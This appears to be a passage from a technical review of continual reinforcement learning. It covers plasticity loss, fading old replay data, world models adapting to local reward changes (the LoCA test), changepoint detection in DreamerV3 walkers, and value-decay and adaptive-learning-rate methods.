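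A simulated ant learning to walk with PPO, an algorithm that trains on recent experience and keeps no long-term replay buffer, showed the same decline. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, the ant adapted less and less well. When the friction never changed, its performance rose for about three million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. The decline can therefore occur without a changing environment or a buffer full of old data.

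Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, or almost never active. Dohare and colleagues addressed this with continual backpropagation, which replaces the least useful units a few at a time. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent inputs. It then gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units are exempt from replacement for a while. In one network with 512 units in its last hidden layer, the method replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 updates. With continual backpropagation and a small L2 penalty, the ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps at constant friction.

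L2 penalties alone also reduced the loss of plasticity in many of these tests, although they had not helped the over-trained agent of Nikishin and colleagues. Normalisation, which keeps value estimates from diverging, made the loss of plasticity worse. These are evidently different faults, though one can lead to another. Hussing and colleagues found that when inflated values suddenly fell, the critic's internal representation sometimes collapsed into a few dimensions. Only some agents recovered after seeing new data.

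Dormant units are also a poor warning sign of divergence. In Bu and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, critics with more than three-quarters of their units dormant kept improving. On Walker2d at four updates per step, 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seed diverged within 80,000 steps. Growth in the value estimates up to step 15,000 could distinguish a run that would diverge from one that would not about 78% of the time, and 98% of the time on a similar ant task, while the share of dormant units did no better than chance.

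Plasticity can be measured directly. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add random offsets to a network's current outputs and train a copy to match the result for a fixed number of updates. If the error is L₀ before this training and L₁ after it, plasticity is

P = (L₀ − L₁)/L₀

which is the fraction of the error that the network managed to remove. Because the targets start from whatever the network already predicts, the score does not depend on whether those predictions are right. A network with badly wrong expectations can score highly.

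Bordne and Biedenkapp used this measure to study SAC with noisy sensors and noisy actions. Plasticity fell most early in training. Noise sped up the loss on harder tasks but sometimes helped preserve plasticity on easier ones. Resets improved final scores on the two harder tasks, and their relative advantage grew with sensor noise, but they gave no benefit on the third task, walker-run. Adding layer normalisation to resets made results worse at every level of sensor noise, though not with noisy actions. In the most difficult conditions, the main cause of failure was again unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. The experiments used only five runs per setting, so the finer rankings are uncertain.

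### Letting old experience fade

Resets replace the network but leave the buffer unchanged, and training still samples old and new experience with equal probability. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, point out that the agent therefore trains far more in total on the oldest steps, because they have been in the buffer longest. If β is the replay ratio (updates per step) multiplied by the number of stored steps in each update, an agent that has taken N steps will have trained on step t about β ln(N/t) times. With a replay ratio of 10, 256 stored steps in each update and a million steps in all, the agent trains about 36,800 times on its first step, 1,770 times on step 500,000 and 270 times on step 900,000.

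Resets reduce this imbalance for the current network, because most of the early repetitions trained networks that resets have since erased. Kang and colleagues argue that resets cannot correct the imbalance, which is true of the total across all the networks. Suppose the last full reset came at step 800,000. By step one million, the current network has trained about 570 times on each step from before the reset, including the very first, and 270 times on step 900,000. The imbalance is then about two to one instead of more than a hundred to one.

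Experimental evidence suggests that resets solve only part of the problem. Even with seven resets and layer normalisation, the critic's error on the newest experience increased during training. Part of that increase may be harmless, since a more skilful agent earns larger rewards and its critic therefore has larger numbers to predict.

Their algorithm, Forget and Grow, reduces the chance of choosing a stored step as it ages. The weight of a step is

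w = max(τ, (1 − ε)^age)

with ε = 0.00001 and τ = 0.1. A step loses half its weight after about 69,000 further steps and reaches the minimum, a tenth of its original weight, after about 230,000. The minimum matters because without it old experience would practically vanish, and Kang and colleagues found that this can harm performance. The "grow" part adds new layers to the critic after each reset, so that some of its capacity has never trained on the earliest data.

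Adding both fading and growth to an SAC agent that already used resets raised its final score by 53% on a humanoid walking task and by 27% on HalfCheetah. The full algorithm generally outperformed three strong competitors across 41 tasks, although with only three runs per task. It takes more computation and longer training, and it still resets the network up to seven times, so fading only supplements resets.

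Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, derive a similar remedy from theory. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of a uniformly sampled buffer, so its influence on the next update also shrinks as 1/k, as in the sample average from the first section. They counter this by reducing each step's weight linearly with age, down to a minimum. They report better results with three algorithms on both video games and simulated bodies. The 1/k result is exact only when the critic's targets are fixed, which in practice happens only at the end of an episode.

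However, a step's age is only a rough guide to its usefulness. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) notes that an agent learns little from a new step if the critic already predicts it well. The paper's method gives the highest priority to steps that are both recent and badly predicted. In a world with fixed physics, an old record of a fall still accurately shows the result of that action, but fading it helps because it is less relevant to what the agent now does.

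If the physics did change, old experience would fade slowly at this rate. Suppose the change came after 500,000 steps. With Kang and colleagues' settings, experience from before the change would still make up half of the training data about 100,000 steps later. Equal sampling would take 500,000 steps to reach the same point. An agent that detected the change could delete the old data at once, as a later section discusses.

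## World models after the reward changes in one place

Giving old experience less weight works only if age is a good guide to what is out of date. When one part of an environment changes, old records of that part become wrong, but equally old records of everywhere else are still right. Suppose a robot has learned about two charging stations, and the better one loses most of its power. After a few visits to the failing station, the robot should change its route from every room in the building, although it has seen nothing new in most of them. In principle this is easy with a world model, because the model already represents how the rooms connect, so the robot only has to correct one reward and plan again.

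### A test borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use changes of this kind to test whether an animal plans. In a devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food and later learns, away from the lever, that the food makes it ill. If the rat then presses less, it must have combined two things it learned separately. A model-free learner, which stores only how well each action has turned out, would keep pressing until the pressing itself had bad results.

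Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, looked for both kinds of learning in people. Participants made two choices in a row, and each first choice usually led to one pair of options but occasionally to another. After a win that followed an unusual transition, a planner would switch to the other first choice, because it leads to the winning option more reliably, while a model-free learner would repeat the first choice it had just made. The participants' behaviour showed both influences.

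Van Seijen and colleagues turned this idea into a test for machines, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), in *The LoCA Regret* (2020). Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified it. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2. Around T1 is a small area, the T1-zone, which the agent can enter but cannot leave until the episode ends. The simplified test has two main phases:

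1. In Phase 1, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent starts each episode at a random place and trains until its performance is close to the best possible.
2. In Phase 2, T1 pays 1 and T2 still pays 2. Nobody tells the agent about the change. It starts every training episode inside the T1-zone, so all its new data come from there.

In both phases, the experimenters regularly pause learning and measure how much reward the agent earns from starting points across the environment. They call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best possible score in both phases, and non-adaptive if it does so only in Phase 1. If it never reaches that level in Phase 1, they draw no conclusion about whether it is adaptive.

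The change affects one reward but reverses the best behaviour almost everywhere. With a discount γ of 0.97, as in Wan and colleagues' grid world, a reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 steps further away (0.97²³ ≈ 0.496). In Phase 1 the agent should therefore head for T1 from nearly every starting point. In Phase 2, by the same calculation, it should head for T2, except inside the T1-zone, where T1 is the only goal it can reach.

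The original test had a third phase in which the agent could again start anywhere. This phase measured how much training the agent then needed before it reliably went to T2. Wan and colleagues dropped that measure because almost any learner improves once it can see the whole environment, whether or not it plans. They kept the third phase only as a check, since an agent that still fails there may be unable to learn the new task at all, for example because its learning rate has shrunk too far.

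### Three nearly identical planners

Wan and colleagues first tested three simple planners that keep their estimates in tables and use no neural networks. All three update their world models with the constant-step rule from the first section. With the step size of 0.2 used here, an estimate of 4 falls to about 1.3 after ten payments of 1, so the model itself learns about T1 quickly. After each real step, the planner also uses the model to revise the value of one state s:

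V(s) ← maxₐ [r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′|s, a) V(s′)]

Here r̂ is the reward that the model predicts for action a, and p̂ is the predicted probability of arriving in state s′. The planners differ only in which state they revise and how far ahead their model predicts:

| Model predicts | State whose value the planner revises | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | Any state, at random | Learns the task | Adapts |
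| One step ahead | The agent's current state | Learns the task | Fails |
| Two steps ahead | Any state, at random | Learns the task | Fails |

All three planners learned Phase 1 at a similar speed, so the usual comparison on a single task would have given no reason to prefer one. In Phase 2, the two unsuccessful planners earned even less than Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while those planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

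The planner that updates only its current state has a correct model but uses it to update too few states. During Phase 2 it is always in the T1-zone, so it corrects the values there and leaves all the others as they were when T1 gave a reward of 4. When the experimenters place the planner just outside the zone, the states inside have low, correct values and the nearby states outside have high, outdated ones. The planner therefore stays among the states with outdated values and never goes to T2.

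The two-step planner has a different fault, because its predictions depend on the agent's old policy. A two-step model predicts where the agent will be after a chosen action and a second action, which is whatever the agent did next in training. By the end of Phase 1, the agent nearly always headed for T1. If it took an exploratory step away, its next step usually brought it back, so the model learned to predict that a step away from T1 leaves the agent where it started. A planner that relies on this model cannot find a route to T2, although nothing in the environment blocks the way.

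### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Larger agents have related problems. MuZero, known for learning Atari games efficiently, plans by searching ahead in a learned world model. In tests reported in *The LoCA Regret*, it did not adapt effectively to a local change in the reward, even on simple tasks.

Wan and colleagues think part of the reason is the same failure to update values away from the agent's current position. MuZero searches only a limited distance ahead and uses its value function beyond that. It trains the value function partly on estimates that it calculated when it visited each state and stored in its replay buffer. After the reward changes, the buffer holds outdated value estimates as well as outdated observations. The estimates for states outside the T1-zone date from Phase 1, and training on them again reproduces the old values.

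Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images. PlaNet searches for a good sequence of actions each time it acts. DreamerV2 trains an actor and a critic on experience that its world model generates. The task was to move the tip of a two-jointed arm onto one of two targets in opposite corners and keep it there. In one version, the replay buffer kept everything. In the other, the experimenters emptied it at each change of phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement, which gave the agent a hint it would not normally have. Neither agent adapted in either version, even with the best settings found in a search.

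Maps of DreamerV2's predicted reward at each arm position show that when the buffer kept everything, the prediction for T1 stayed too high throughout Phases 2 and 3. Old records of T1 interfered with the new ones. When the experimenters emptied the buffer, the prediction for T1 was correct by the end of Phase 2, but the predictions for the rest of the map were completely wrong. The network had trained only on the T1-zone throughout the phase, and catastrophic forgetting had erased what it had learned about T2.

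Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, later found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of Phase 2. A simple calculation makes sense of that number. An old image of the arm on T1 looks the same as a new one, so a network that minimises its average squared error will predict the average of the rewards attached to them. If a share x of those records predates the change, the average is

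4x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 3x

This equals 2.5 when half the records are old. It stays above 2, the reward for T2, until x falls to one third. New records of T1 must therefore outnumber old ones by more than two to one before even a perfect planner would prefer T2.

Waiting for that ratio doesn't solve the problem, because every new record in Phase 2 comes from the T1-zone, and these records gradually crowd out those of everywhere else. On a small grid with 256 distinct states, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues saw agents with large buffers adapt for a while and then get worse. They attribute the brief success to a period when most records of T1 were new but enough records of other places remained, and the decline to the loss of those other records. Lost records can't fully explain the decline, because the largest buffer had room for all 1.8 million steps. But by the end, only a sixth of its contents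 came from Phase 1, which may have been too little to preserve what the network had learned about the other states.

The remedies for overfitting in the previous section don't resolve this dilemma between stale data and forgetting. A network reset and retrained on the same buffer would learn the same average. Giving older records less weight would reduce the influence of the old T1 reward, but also that of the T2 reward, which is still correct.

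DreamerV2 with a full buffer also did badly in Phase 3, when it could go anywhere, and it still hadn't switched to T2 after much longer training. The fault therefore persists after the agent is no longer confined to one corner. Confining an agent for half a million steps may be unrealistic, but it makes the fault easy to diagnose.

Wan and colleagues built one agent that adapted, but it used no neural networks. It divides the possible states into overlapping tiles with their own adjustable numbers, so learning about one place hardly affects another. It learns its model from each new step and stores only a list of visited states to plan from, which doesn't become outdated when a reward changes. They tested it on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must climb a hill. The agent came close to the best possible score in Phase 2, even when random moves replaced half of its own. Tiles are practical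 for two numbers such as position and speed, but hardly for camera images. When Wan and colleagues used neural networks instead, the agent failed with every buffer size they tried.

### Deleting only the old records near new ones

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks and changed the rule for deleting experience. An ordinary full buffer discards its oldest record, wherever that record came from. Their buffer, called LoFo (for local forgetting), discards the oldest record from the same neighbourhood as the new one. To do this, the agent needs a measure of which states are close together, and it learns one at the start by moving at random. It trains a network f that turns each state into a list of numbers, with the loss

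‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²

Here s′ is a state one action away from s, and the sum runs over a set of other states s̄. The first term pulls neighbouring states together. The second keeps the others apart by pushing their total squared distance from s towards a fixed positive number β. After this initial training, the network f stays fixed, and the buffer works as follows:

1. When a new record arrives, find every stored record whose starting state lies within a set distance of the new one.
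2. If there are already N or more of them, delete the oldest.
3. Add the new record.

After about N new visits to a neighbourhood, all its old records are gone. The buffer keeps its records of T2 no matter how long the agent stays near T1. It can also be much smaller than an ordinary buffer. On the 256-state grid, it held 100 records per state, or 25,600 in total, compared with 1.8 million in the best ordinary buffer. On Mountain Car, it held about 30,000 instead of 4.5 million.

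PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. For these agents, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues erased only the outdated reward and kept the images and movements, which were still correct because the arm moved as it did before. With this change, both agents came close to the best possible score in Phase 2. DreamerV2's prediction for T1 fell to about 1, while its predictions elsewhere remained reasonably accurate. DreamerV2 also adapted in a harder version in which the targets moved between episodes.

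The rule for deleting records from the buffer matters more than the buffer's size. With a small ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted T1 correctly but forgot T2. Reservoir sampling, which keeps a random selection of everything the agent has seen, also failed when Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tried it with a simpler agent on Mountain Car. It is as likely to keep old records of T1 as old records of T2.

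Local forgetting has several limitations. The agent compares each new record with every stored one, which is slow if the buffer is large. Its random movement at the start must reach all the places that matter, which is unlikely in a large environment. The distance measure is fixed, so it would become outdated if a closed door made two neighbouring rooms far apart. The tasks were also short, with the arm needing about 25 actions on average to reach a target. Choosing N involves the same trade-off between speed and noise as choosing α in the first section.

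The method also assumes that a change in one place is not evidence of changes elsewhere. If every red target lost its value at once, an agent with this buffer would keep its old expectation about each red target until it visited that target. The LoCA test does not measure whether an agent that has switched to T2 would explore enough to notice if T1 recovered.

### Separate models for separate regions

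Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the world model as well as the buffer. Their agent explores at random and then groups states by the rewards it found there. In every run, the groups were T1, T2 and everywhere else. In the simpler version, each group has its own buffer and its own complete world model. In the version that uses fewer resources, the groups share one network and one buffer, but each has its own list of records and its own reward head, a final part of the network that predicts only that group's rewards.

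The agent also trains a classifier to detect rewards that do not fit what it has seen, using invented rewards as examples of the mismatch. When the reward at T1 is 1 instead of 4, the classifier detects an anomaly and the agent identifies the group it belongs to. The agent then discards all the old records for that group at once and retrains only the corresponding model or reward head. New data from T1 cannot overwrite the predictions for T2, because the agent does not use them to train that part of the model.

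Both versions adapted much faster than local forgetting on Mountain Car and the small grid. The more efficient version also did so with PlaNet and Dreamer on the arm tasks. This is unsurprising, since the agent deletes all the stale records as soon as it detects a change, whereas local forgetting replaces them one at a time. The simpler version needed three times the memory and running time of an ordinary agent, but the more efficient version needed about as much as an ordinary agent.

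Alver and colleagues also made the test harder by adding noise to every reward and, in one variant, making the T1-zone slippery in Phase 2. The results followed the same pattern. The version that freezes the part of the network that predicts movement cannot have learned about the slipping. It could still pass because slipping inside the T1-zone doesn't change which goal is better from outside, so the slippery variant is weak evidence that this version can handle changed physics.

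The test suits this method unusually well because the three groups match the places where the reward can change. If a new reward instead appeared somewhere in the large "everywhere else" group, the agent would discard its records of that entire region, most of them still correct, and would have to explore it again. A false alarm would have the same effect. Local forgetting is slower, but a mistake removes only a few records.

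### Evidence from later agents

The LoCA results for PlaNet and DreamerV2 are from 2022 and 2023, and DreamerV3 has since succeeded DreamerV2. Alver and colleagues refer to all three versions of Dreamer together, so we cannot attribute their results to DreamerV3 in particular. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, still relies on the 2022 results when it discusses whether world models can revise outdated predictions selectively. It also notes that LoCA tests one narrow kind of change and returns the agent to a chosen starting area after every episode. Passing the test would therefore not show that an agent can keep its knowledge up to date over a long, uninterrupted life.

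Several later projects study related problems but don't answer this question. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the speed at which simulated bodies had to run. A version of Dreamer that infers its current task from experience broke down when the target speed changed every 200 steps, and its designers began to experiment with reducing the influence of older steps. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) avoids stale rewards by giving the agent the correct reward function, so the agent only has to learn the environment's dynamics. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, adapts robots to changed physical conditions and leaves reward changes to future work.

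Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tests more directly the step from a correct model to correct behaviour. He trained DreamerV3-family agents on a sequence of tasks with a replay buffer that kept everything. The world model could still distinguish rewarded from unrewarded situations in the old tasks about as well as before, but the actor could no longer perform them. Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore a lost skill using only experience it generated. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that experience failed in all three runs, while training the actor to imitate the generated sequences that were graded highly succeeded in all three.

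In Nijjer's experiment, unlike in LoCA, the old rewards were still valid, so keeping all the data did not harm the world model. But his result means that correcting a reward prediction may not be enough to correct an agent's behaviour. DreamerV2's actor did follow its corrected model in the local forgetting experiments, on a short task with two targets. Nijjer's experiment had only three runs per condition, too few to show how often the actor would fail to follow a corrected model.

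LoCA also puts the agent right next to the change, whereas an agent in ordinary use has to come across it. In *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026), agents moved through a maze in which a gate on their planned route closed. An agent that could not update kept to the old route and failed, while one that could update recovered, but only after the gate came into view. It recovered sooner the further it could see. Even a perfect rule for deleting stale records would not have helped before then, because the agent had no evidence that anything had changed.

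Deleting old data can also be a mistake when the change is temporary. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with DreamerV3 by weakening the joints of a simulated walker. Training on recent experience alone gave better results after a permanent change, but worse results when the original strength kept returning or when nothing had changed. It therefore helps to detect whether a change has happened before discarding data, and *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) combines forgetting with a change detector.

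## A simulated walker whose physics change without warning

A change in gravity makes every movement an agent has recorded inaccurate at once, whereas a change in one reward leaves most of its experience correct. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Everest Yang tests whether an agent can notice a change in physics by itself and what it should then discard. Yang trained a DreamerV3 agent to make a simulated two-legged body walk, until it earned a return of about 900 out of a possible 1,000. After a further 40,000 frames, Yang either doubled gravity, to imitate a heavy load, or halved the strength of the motors, to imitate wear. Yang gave the agent no explicit signal of the change.

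### Detecting the change from prediction errors

DreamerV3's world model converts sensor readings into a compressed description of the body's state. At each step it predicts the next description, then corrects the prediction when the new readings arrive. The prediction is a prior and the corrected description is a posterior, in the sense of the first section, and the dynamics loss measures how far apart they are. When the physics change, the predictions become less accurate and the loss rises. The agent already computes this loss for training, so monitoring it takes almost no extra computation. A language model that answers questions about current events gets no such regular check.

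One high reading could be chance, so Yang uses CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Every 100 frames, the detector takes a reading of the loss and calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its recent average. It then updates a running total S:

S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 8. Subtracting 0.5 at each reading makes S shrink while readings are ordinary. S cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. If S starts at zero, a steady z of 3 adds 2.5 per reading and raises the alarm at the fourth reading. A steady z of 1 adds 0.5 per reading and raises it at the seventeenth, while a steady z of 0.5 never raises it.

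A lower threshold gives faster but less reliable alarms. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, the example's original threshold would give a false alarm about every 19,000 readings, by a standard approximation. Lowering the threshold to 4 would move the example's alarms to the second and ninth readings, but would give a false alarm about every 340 readings. Yang's readings are slightly smoothed and therefore not independent, so false alarms are more frequent than these estimates.

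The average used to compute z has to roll forward because the agent is still learning, so its loss drifts even when the physics stay the same. Suppose the loss rises by 0.005 standard deviations per reading. With a fixed baseline, z passes 0.5 after 100 readings and the alarm goes off at the 157th, although the physics haven't changed. Yang's baseline uses 100 recent readings and excludes the latest few, so z levels off at about 0.27 and the alarm never goes off.

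The detector also misses real changes if they are slow enough. A motor that wore out gradually could raise the loss at the same rate and never trigger the detector. Even a sudden change can be missed if it is small, because the raised readings soon enter the baseline. If the loss jumped by 0.8 standard deviations and stayed there, with no noise, S would climb to about 6 and then fall.

With the detector in control, Yang tested only doubled gravity. The alarm went off 200 to 1,000 frames after the change in all three runs, with no false alarm before it. However, 40,000 frames contain only 400 readings, so three runs are too few to measure how often false alarms occur.

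### Discarding the data or discarding the model

In the main comparison, Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change, so that detection delays would not affect the results. One agent carried on training with its full buffer of about 150,000 steps. A second kept its networks but cut the buffer's limit to 10,000 steps. New experience then replaced the remaining old records within roughly 10,000 frames. A third gave new random weights to the part of its world model that predicts what happens next, while keeping its policy and the part that interprets the sensors. These are the average returns over three runs:

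| Change | Frames since the change | Carry on | Discard old data | Rebuild the dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The agent that carried on never recovered. Discarding old data gave better results than rebuilding the model in both periods. Rebuilding caused a second crash while the new model learned from scratch, but the agent then caught up. In the later period, discarding data scored 56, 23 and 2 points higher in the three runs with weakened motors, so Yang calls the result a tie and claims only a faster recovery. Yang's explanation is that the change affected how the body moves but not how the sensors describe it, so most of what the networks had learned was still useful.

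It is less clear why rebuilding worked so well. Yang presents it as a replacement for discarding data, which implies the rebuilt model trained on the full buffer. If so, stale data cannot fully explain why the first agent stayed at 173, because the rebuilt model reached 440 with the same stale records. But Yang also writes that the two responses differ only in whether the agent discards its learned dynamics, which would mean both discarded old data. The comparison would then show only that discarding the model as well takes extra time.

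None of the agents got back to 900. The experiment didn't include an agent trained from the start under doubled gravity, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects a harder task. All three runs also began from the same trained agent on the same task, so they show how much the outcome varies after the change, but not whether a differently trained walker or another body would respond the same way.

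### When old data are worth keeping

Discarding old data hurt performance when the change was milder. With gravity at 1.5 times its normal strength, the agent that kept its old data returned to about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still accurate enough to be useful.

A follow-up by Yang, Skye Thompson and George Konidaris, *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explains this with a simple calculation. Suppose an agent estimates one number by averaging N records, each with noise of standard deviation σ. A share ρ of the records predates the change and is wrong by an amount M. The expected squared error is ρ²M² + σ²/N, where the first term comes from stale records and the second from noise. If the agent keeps only the newest w records, of which a share q is stale, the error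 becomes q²M² + σ²/w. Discarding therefore helps only if

M²(ρ² − q²) > σ²(1/w − 1/N)

With 900 old records and 100 new ones, keeping only the new ones helps if M is more than about 0.105σ. Soon after the change, with 990 old records and 10 new ones, keeping the newest 100 helps only if M is more than 0.23σ, because 90 of those 100 are from before the change.

The formula leaves out everything specific to neural networks, so the threshold for a walker has to come from experiments. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris used five runs per condition and compared training on the full buffer with training on the newest 10,000 steps:

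| Condition | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved permanently | 177 | 323 |
| Strength alternating every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Using only recent data lowered the return by 154 when motor strength was cut by 40%, but raised it by 68 in a matching set of runs with a 50% cut. The better choice therefore switched from the full buffer to recent data somewhere between the two cuts. A random sample of 10,000 steps from the whole history did worse than the full buffer, so a smaller buffer is not better in itself.

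These agents began using the short buffer 40,000 frames before the change, so it put them at a disadvantage while their old data were still correct. When motor strength was permanently halved, clearing the buffer once, at the moment of the change, gave a return of 425, compared with 288 for the short buffer and 220 for the full one. This is good evidence that it helps to know when the change happens. But when the original strength kept returning, clearing the buffer once gave 312, compared with 487 for keeping all the data.

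A simulated cheetah controlled by DreamerV3 showed the same pattern as the walker. Using only recent data raised its return by 184 points after permanent damage to one motor, but lowered it by 126 when the change came and went. The benefit also depends on the agent. After damage to one motor, DreamerV3's walker gained 172 points from using only recent data, while another world-model agent, TD-MPC2, gained 8, within the margin of error. TD-MPC2 already scored about 800 with its full buffer, compared with 232 for DreamerV3, so it had less to gain. Under a recurring change, using only recent data lowered TD-MPC2's return by 123 points.

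Detecting a change was easier than deciding how to respond to it. The team built a second detector, which compares the motor commands with the resulting changes in joint speed. It located the permanent halving one episode late in all five runs, working from complete recordings. A rule then chose a buffer using the detector's estimates of the size of the change and of how well age separated stale records from fresh ones. The rule picked the better buffer in only three of the five runs, and in 19 of 24 recordings when recurring changes were included. An agent would have to make the same choice without seeing the rest of the recording.

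### Letting unvisited values fade

Discarding records does not directly correct the value of a place the agent has stopped visiting, because its value function may still hold the old estimate. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, make such estimates fade. During training, the agent picks random states from all the possible ones, wherever it has been recently, and moves the value of each action there towards a fixed baseline b:

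Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + ηb

New rewards counteract the pull toward b where the agent goes often, and elsewhere the estimate approaches b. The method needs no change detector because the fading is continuous.

The choice of baseline b can determine whether an agent retries an option it has abandoned. The agent in the first section never discovered that its second option had improved from 0.5 to 0.9, because the first kept returning 0.8. If its estimate for the second option faded towards b = 1 with η = 0.015, the estimate would pass 0.8 after 61 updates and the agent would try that option again. With b = 0, the estimate would fall and the agent would never try the option again.

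Fading also erases estimates that are still right. Störck and colleagues compare upper limits on the error from keeping an old estimate and the error from forgetting it completely, which returns it to b. Suppose an estimate was wrong by ε when the agent last updated it, τ steps ago, and the true value can move by at most Δ per step. The estimate could now be wrong by as much as ε + Δτ. Forgetting completely gives the lower limit if this is larger than the distance between b and the true value, and not forgetting at all does if it is smaller. The agent knows neither quantity, so partial forgetting is a compromise.

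They added fading to SAC and to DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action. They tested it on three tasks with gradually changing physics and three in which the rewarded target switched. Fading raised the average return on all six tasks and beat periodic network resets on each. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart with pushes that gradually weaken, the average return rose from 99 to 394. PPO, which keeps no long-term buffer, did better than fading on three tasks, including CartPole, where it scored 476, but it failed to learn one task at all. Fading had the best average rank, 2.0 against 2.3 for PPO, although the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

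These gains may not come mainly from forgetting outdated values, because fading also improved learning on most of the tasks when nothing changed. In a version of Mountain Car whose engine slowly loses power, the agent loses a point at every step, so all true values are negative. But ordinary DQN's estimates grew into the thousands, while fading kept them to a few tens. Hussing and colleagues found the same kind of runaway growth in overtrained critics. Fading limits this growth whatever its cause, because it constantly pulls estimates towards a baseline.

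The method also needs a way to generate plausible states. This is easy when a state consists of a position and a speed, or is one of the 2,016 possible arrangements in a small grid game. It is harder for camera images, because random pixels almost never form a realistic one.

### Learning faster after a surprise

An agent can instead keep all its estimates and change how quickly it revises them. MORPHIN, a method that de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, propose for agents that store values in a table, raises the step size when a prediction is badly wrong. If δ is the gap between the predicted value and what the agent observes, the step size becomes

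α* = α + (α_max − α)/(1 + e^(k − |δ|))

With the paper's setting of k = 5, an error near zero leaves the step size almost at its normal value α. An error of 5 moves it halfway to the maximum, and an error of 10 moves it 99% of the way.

A larger step size does not help if the agent never returns to the option that changed. MORPHIN therefore also monitors the total reward per episode with the Page-Hinkley test, which is related to CUSUM. When the test signals a change, the agent acts at random again, then gradually returns to the actions it currently rates best. It keeps its table of values throughout.

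De la Rosa and colleagues tested this on a 9 × 9 grid where the goal moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. Over 1,500 episodes, MORPHIN needed about 23,300 steps, compared with 40,700 for an ordinary learner. After each of three changes, MORPHIN settled on a new route within 136 to 175 episodes. The ordinary learner took 256 episodes after the first change and did not settle in time after the others. The ordinary learner had almost stopped exploring by then, so much of MORPHIN's advantage may come from exploring again. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of the learning rate.

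The formula could also create a biased prior when nothing has changed. If an option usually gives no reward but occasionally gives a large one, the large reward causes a bigger error and therefore a larger step size. The estimate can then settle above the true average. Because the grid's rewards were fixed, testing on it could not reveal this problem.

In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic and recovered quickly, but missed a later decrease. Rewards in lighter traffic fell within the earlier range, so its test did not flag the change. A detector based on prediction errors, like Yang's, might have detected it, because a model trained on heavy traffic would predict the queues wrongly even though the task had become easier.

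### Fast and slow learners

A single learning rate has to suit both temporary and lasting changes. To avoid this compromise, Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split the value estimate into a permanent part and a transient part:

V(s) = V_P(s) + V_T(s)

When a reward differs from the prediction, the agent quickly adjusts V_T. Occasionally, it moves V_P slightly towards the current total, then shrinks V_T or resets it to zero.

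Suppose a road has a value of 0.8 until roadworks reduce it to 0.2. V_T soon falls to −0.6 while V_P stays at 0.8, so their total is 0.2. If the road reopens before V_P has moved, resetting V_T to zero immediately restores the old estimate. If the roadworks continue and each update moves V_P a tenth of the way to the total, V_P falls to 0.74 after one update and to 0.41 after ten.

Anand and Precup use a neural network for the permanent part and a table for the transient part. Only similar observations share entries in the table, so the agent can correct one situation without disturbing the rest, as Wan and colleagues' agent could with tiles. In a task with images, where the rewarded action changed every 100,000 steps without notice, the agent adapted quickly, but a version with neural networks for both parts failed to learn. In another test, with one change, the agent adapted faster than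 several agents that were told when the change occurred, including one that reset its whole network at that moment.

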